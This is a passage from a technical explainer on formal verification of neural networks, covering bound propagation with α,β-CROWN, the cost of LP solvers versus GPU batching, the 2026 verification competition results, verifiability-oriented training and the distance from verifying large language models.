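These networks are far larger than those in the dReal study, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The power-grid queries may also be easier than their size suggests, because their designers adjusted the permitted violations until a simple attack could no longer find a counterexample. This may leave many of the queries with the comfortable margin that linear bounds need.

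## What the costs mean for the size of network that can be verified

A case-splitting verifier's running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time for each, and both vary widely. On the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made 1.5 million splits in 394,517 seconds, about a quarter of a second per split. In Davis and Wu's tests on an image classifier, α,β-CROWN visited 9,096 search nodes in 17.9 seconds on average, about 2 milliseconds per node. These figures come from different years, machines and networks, so the ratio of about 130 is only a rough guide. Much of the difference comes from replacing LPs with bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU).

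### One backward pass

To see how bound propagation works, add one more ReLU to the small network:

h = ReLU(y − 0.5), z = y − h

The new ReLU removes whatever part of y exceeds 0.5, so z is the smaller of |x| and 0.5. Suppose the verifier is computing an upper bound on z for x between −1 and 1. It has already bounded y between 0 and 1, so y − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the new ReLU is unstable.

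The pass starts at the output and works back to the input:

1. In z = y − h, the coefficient of h is negative, so a lower bound on h gives an upper bound on z. The line s(y − 0.5) lies on or below the ReLU for any slope s from 0 to 1. Substituting it for h gives z ≤ (1 − s)y + 0.5s.
2. Since y = f₁ + f₂, this becomes z ≤ (1 − s)(f₁ + f₂) + 0.5s.
3. The coefficients of f₁ and f₂ are now positive, so the pass uses the upper sides of their triangles, (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1, which leaves z ≤ 1 − 0.5s.

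Here x cancels, but in general some multiple of each input remains. The pass then replaces each input with whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

Every slope gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. With s = 0 the bound is 1, and with s = 1 it is 0.5, the true maximum. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for these slopes, which the tool adjusts by following the gradient of the bound. In this example, the gradient always points towards s = 1. In a large network, the best slopes differ from neuron to neuron, and the tool runs the pass repeatedly to improve them.

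A pass uses each weight about once, so it takes about 13,000 multiplications for an ACAS Xu network. The verifier also needs bounds on the input of every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. Computing these bounds takes one shorter pass per neuron, or at most about 4 million multiplications for all 300.

Simplex takes far more arithmetic. If every ReLU is unstable, the relaxed LP has 905 equations, 305 for the affine maps and two for each triangle. (The third side, f ≥ 0, is a simple bound.) Written out in full, the tableau has about 276,000 entries, and one pivot may change all of them. A single pivot can therefore take over 20 times as much arithmetic as a backward pass from the output, and an LP of this size may need hundreds of pivots. Good solvers reduce the work by exploiting the zeros in the tableau and never writing it out in full, but simplex still takes more arithmetic.

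### Split constraints as multipliers

After a case split, the backward pass still looks for the worst case over the whole input box, even though the split has excluded some of those inputs.

Take query B with the left ReLU active, so that f₁ = x and x ≥ 0. The query requires y − x to be at least 0.5. Since y − x = f₂, the triangle gives

y − x ≤ (1 − x)/2

The right-hand side reaches 1 at x = −1, which this subproblem does not allow. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced a way to include the split constraint without an LP solver. The pass adds βx to the right-hand side, where the multiplier β is any number that is not negative. Because x ≥ 0 in this subproblem, the addition can only raise the right-hand side, so the bound remains valid:

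y − x ≤ (1 − x)/2 + βx

| β | Largest value for x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

The best bound is 0.5, which is also the optimum of the relaxed LP for this case. By LP duality, the best slopes and multipliers always give the same result as the LP if the LP and the pass use the same bounds on the neurons.

A bound of 0.5 does not refute query B, because the query allows equality. But the verifier can apply the same technique to the input of the right ReLU. Without a multiplier, b₂ = −x can be as large as 1. With β = 1, the bound is −x + x = 0, so the right ReLU is inactive and y − x = 0. This refutes the case, and the other case is symmetrical.

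If the split makes a ReLU inactive, its input b is at most 0, and the pass subtracts βb instead of adding it. Either way, the extra work is one addition per split neuron. *Beta-CROWN* uses lower bounds rather than upper ones, which reverses the signs, but any non-negative β still gives a valid bound. The tool can therefore stop adjusting the multipliers at any time and keep the best bound so far, whereas the version of simplex that SMT solvers use gives no bound if it is stopped early.

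### Many cheap subproblems or a few expensive ones

Thousands of subproblems can share one backward pass because they have the same weights and differ only in their neuron bounds, slopes and multipliers. If each subproblem's coefficients form one row of a matrix, a single matrix multiplication moves all of them back through a layer. GPUs do this fast because they apply the same operation to many numbers at once.

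Simplex is poorly suited to GPUs. Each pivot depends on the result of the previous one, so the pivots have to run in sequence. Different subproblems also usually need different pivots, so a GPU cannot apply the same operations to all of them at once. A machine with 64 processor cores can solve 64 linear programs at the same time, while one GPU batch holds thousands of subproblems.

Suppose a fast bound takes 2 milliseconds and an LP takes 260 milliseconds, the same ratio of 130 as before. The LP is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a factor of more than 130. Closing every branch of the search one level earlier halves the number of subproblems, so the LP has to close branches about seven levels earlier to match the fast bound's total time. If it closes them three levels earlier, the search has an eighth as many subproblems but takes about 16 times as long. If it closes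 them ten levels earlier, the search is about eight times faster.

Saving ten levels is most plausible when the property holds by a narrow margin, because a slightly loose bound then stays on the wrong side of the threshold through many splits. LPs are also more attractive on small networks, where each one takes little time to solve. On larger networks, reducing the number of subproblems can help surprisingly little, as Davis and Wu found when they added lookahead to α,β-CROWN.

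### Linear programmes on a GPU

A GPU can solve LPs if the algorithm avoids pivots. The primal–dual hybrid gradient method starts with guesses for the variables and the multipliers, and uses each to correct the other. Each iteration consists mainly of multiplying by the constraint matrix and by its transpose. Researchers at Google presented PDLP, a solver based on this method, in 2021, and others have since written versions for GPUs.

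Such methods can need many thousands of iterations to reach high accuracy, but a proof of UNSAT does not require high accuracy, because a Farkas certificate only has to produce a contradiction. In the earlier example with x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1, the multipliers −2, −2 and 1 gave a sum of at most −2, although the equations require it to be 0. If an approximate solver returns −1.9 for the second multiplier, this leaves the terms 0.1b₁ and −0.1f₁ in the sum. If b₁ and f₁ both lie between 0 and 10, these terms add at most 1, so the sum is still at most −1 and the proof is still valid.

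For a relaxed network, the constraint matrix consists mostly of the network's weights. Each solver iteration would therefore take about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and the solver would do much the same work as a tool that adjusts slopes and β. This may be why the idea has not displaced bound propagation. No tool description in the 2026 competition report mentions an LP solver that runs on a GPU, although a new tool, n2v, solves LPs in batches with the open-source solver HiGHS.

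### The 2026 competition

The organisers of the annual competition run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. In 2026, the eight highest-ranked tools all used the GPU machine, although NNV runs mostly on the CPU. The table gives results for the regular track, which had 3,373 queries and a maximum score of 2,400. The last column includes SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

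| Tool | Score | SAT | UNSAT | Total settled | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries. This figure says more about the benchmarks than about neural networks in general, because each team proposes problems that it considers hard but feasible, with time limits that keep the whole benchmark to a few hours.

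Penalties for wrong answers also affect the score. NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks because of penalties, including 86 on the text benchmark SafeNLP. Without those penalties, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples with gradients and then tries bound propagation without case splits. It found 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN. Each of these proofs has a single subproblem and requires only computing the bounds.

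Vibecheck was new in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, a team at Stony Brook University developed it in two months with the AI system Claude Code. It combines many of the methods covered so far, including bound propagation, star sets and MILP, with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. A tool written this way came second, which suggests that the main techniques are now well documented, though a high score does not show that its code is free of errors.

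Marabou was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition or the seven that the organisers evaluated in 2025, so these competitions provide no evidence of how its current version compares with the other tools.

### What changed since 2025

α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The total scores for the two years are not comparable because the regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Results on single benchmarks allow a better comparison, although several benchmarks contained different queries in the two years.

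| Tool and benchmark | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-100 images | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| α,β-CROWN, power grids | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |
| α,β-CROWN, vision transformers | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| PyRAT, networks in computer systems | 40 of 194 | 163 of 194 |
| NNV, ACAS Xu | 110 of 186 | 177 of 186 |

The leader improved on some benchmarks, and other tools narrowed the gap. The largest network was the same in both years, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that was added to the competition in 2022.

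In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, but at least 19 of these conflict with counterexamples from α,β-CROWN, which found 29 among the same queries. NNV's result was the best on that benchmark under the strictest scoring. When the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. In 2026, NNV settled only 105 of the 200 queries.

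### Where LP and MILP solvers survive

Six of the 13 tools in 2026 listed the commercial solver Gurobi as required or optional. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds for the hidden neurons and then uses a MILP solver. Bright, from the University of Kent, lets users set the conditions under which its GPU search passes a subproblem to a MILP solver. In these combinations, the method that needs less computation removes most of the search space, and the MILP solver handles the rest.

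NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi to solve LPs. nnenum, NNV and n2v still use star sets and solve the associated LPs. This approach remains competitive on small networks. Without a GPU, nnenum settled 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries and every query on two other benchmarks. But on a benchmark of image classifiers with 7 layers of 250 ReLUs each, it settled only 22 of 180 queries under a 30-second limit, while α,β-CROWN settled 152.

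### Why the number of parameters misleads

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the smaller ones were not always easier for PyRAT to verify. It proved 15 of the 18 properties of the largest network, but none of the 68 properties that α,β-CROWN proved for a drone controller with 275 parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
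|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Encoded logical puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
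| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The time limits explain part of the contrast, since a query on the largest network was allowed over 40 times as long as one on the drone controller. The properties being checked also differ greatly. Some VGGNet16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, which can leave most ReLUs fixed in one phase. The drone queries check whether a controller is stable throughout ring-shaped regions of its state space, where the neurons can take widely different values.

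The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the input set instead of the ReLUs. With two inputs, dividing each range into 1,000 parts gives a million small boxes, which a GPU can process in batches, and most ReLUs are stable on a small enough box. This is why lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters are manageable. With 3,072 inputs, just halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

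Perturbation size has a similar effect. In one benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny angle. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 queries, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters.

Unstable ReLUs can make a network harder to verify even if its function does not change. Suppose a ReLU's input b always lies between 1 and 3, so that f = b. One can replace this ReLU with two new ones:

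f = 2 + ReLU(b − 2) − ReLU(2 − b)

This equals b for every b, but both new ReLUs are unstable. At b = 2, the triangle relaxation allows each of their outputs to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the relaxed f can range from 1.5 to 2.5 instead of being exactly 2.

The tool ReluSplitter uses this principle to generate harder benchmarks. It rewrites the network in an existing query so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. The 2026 benchmark mixed original and rewritten queries, some of them from ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120, but PyRAT settled 94, although it had settled every query in the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark. The verifiers also had three times as much time for the rewritten queries as for the originals.

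The number of unstable ReLUs is a better measure of difficulty than the number of parameters, but it is not sufficient. The logical puzzles benchmark uses the same kind of construction as the NP-hardness proofs, with one hidden layer and at most 700 ReLUs. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 UNSAT queries. Four tools settled all 100 queries. This does not contradict the theorems, because puzzles with at most 100 true-or-false variables are also easy for modern SAT solvers. Difficulty ultimately depends on how many splits are needed before the bounds exclude a violation, which nobody can tell from the network in advance.

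The vision transformer benchmark shows that even a small network can be hard to verify. Its two networks have at most three layers, and each pixel may change by only 1/255 of its range. The designers removed queries that simple bound propagation could prove, so the share solved is lower than it would be for randomly chosen images. They also removed queries for which an attack found a counterexample. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 properties as proved, far more than any other tool. This result remains unconfirmed. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because it contains hardly any known counterexamples.

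### Networks trained to be verifiable

Developers can train networks that are easier to verify instead of improving the verifier. With interval bound propagation, the training program computes intervals that contain the class scores for every permitted change to an image. It then penalises the network if the worst values in these intervals would give a wrong label. Training therefore favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, for instance by making more ReLUs stable.

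The strongest current methods combine this penalty with training on attacked images. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Dataset and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Proven robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
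| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier settled about 95% of the 60,000 queries. The other 2,994 timed out, and these alone used about 830 hours of computation. The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which network is more robust at 2/255, because the true figure for the ordinary CNN-7 lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the figure for the wide one lies between 60.28% and 74.61%.

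On CIFAR-10, the larger perturbation led to fewer timeouts, although it leads to more when the network stays the same. These networks were trained for different perturbations, and the training for 8/255 probably restricted the weights more. The training also reduced accuracy. About 57% of the unmodified images were labelled correctly, while ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can exceed 95%.

Kaulen built a competition benchmark from 60 of these queries and deliberately included many slow ones. With an average of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. So training for verifiability makes most queries easier, but the best verifiers still cannot settle some.

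### How far this is from large language models

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many as the largest network in the competition. But parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, so the architecture and the property being verified may be greater obstacles than the size.

Language models are transformers, and the competition's vision transformers are tiny. To make verification feasible, their designers used fewer layers and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler component. α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of 200 local robustness properties. Transformers also multiply computed values together and apply softmax, which contains exponentials, so fixing the phases of any ReLUs does not reduce the query to an LP. No complete procedure is known for exact arithmetic of this kind.

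Language models also have too many possible inputs for a verifier to check separately. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible values. The verifier can use a box that encloses the number vectors representing these prompts, but the box also contains vectors that no text produces. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so a property of the whole answer concerns many runs of the network. Finally, nobody has a set of linear constraints that defines a harmful answer.

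SafeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, avoids these problems by leaving the language model out of the query. A language model first converts each sentence into a vector, which the designers reduce to 30 numbers. The network under test has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and sorts these vectors into two classes, for example to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. For each query, the verifier must determine whether every vector in a box around the variants of one sentence gets the right class. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

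A counterexample here is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only sentences whose vectors fall inside the box, so it may not cover an unusual rewording. The designers suggest that such a classifier could screen the inputs of a larger system. The proof would then apply only to the classifier, leaving the language model behind it unverified.
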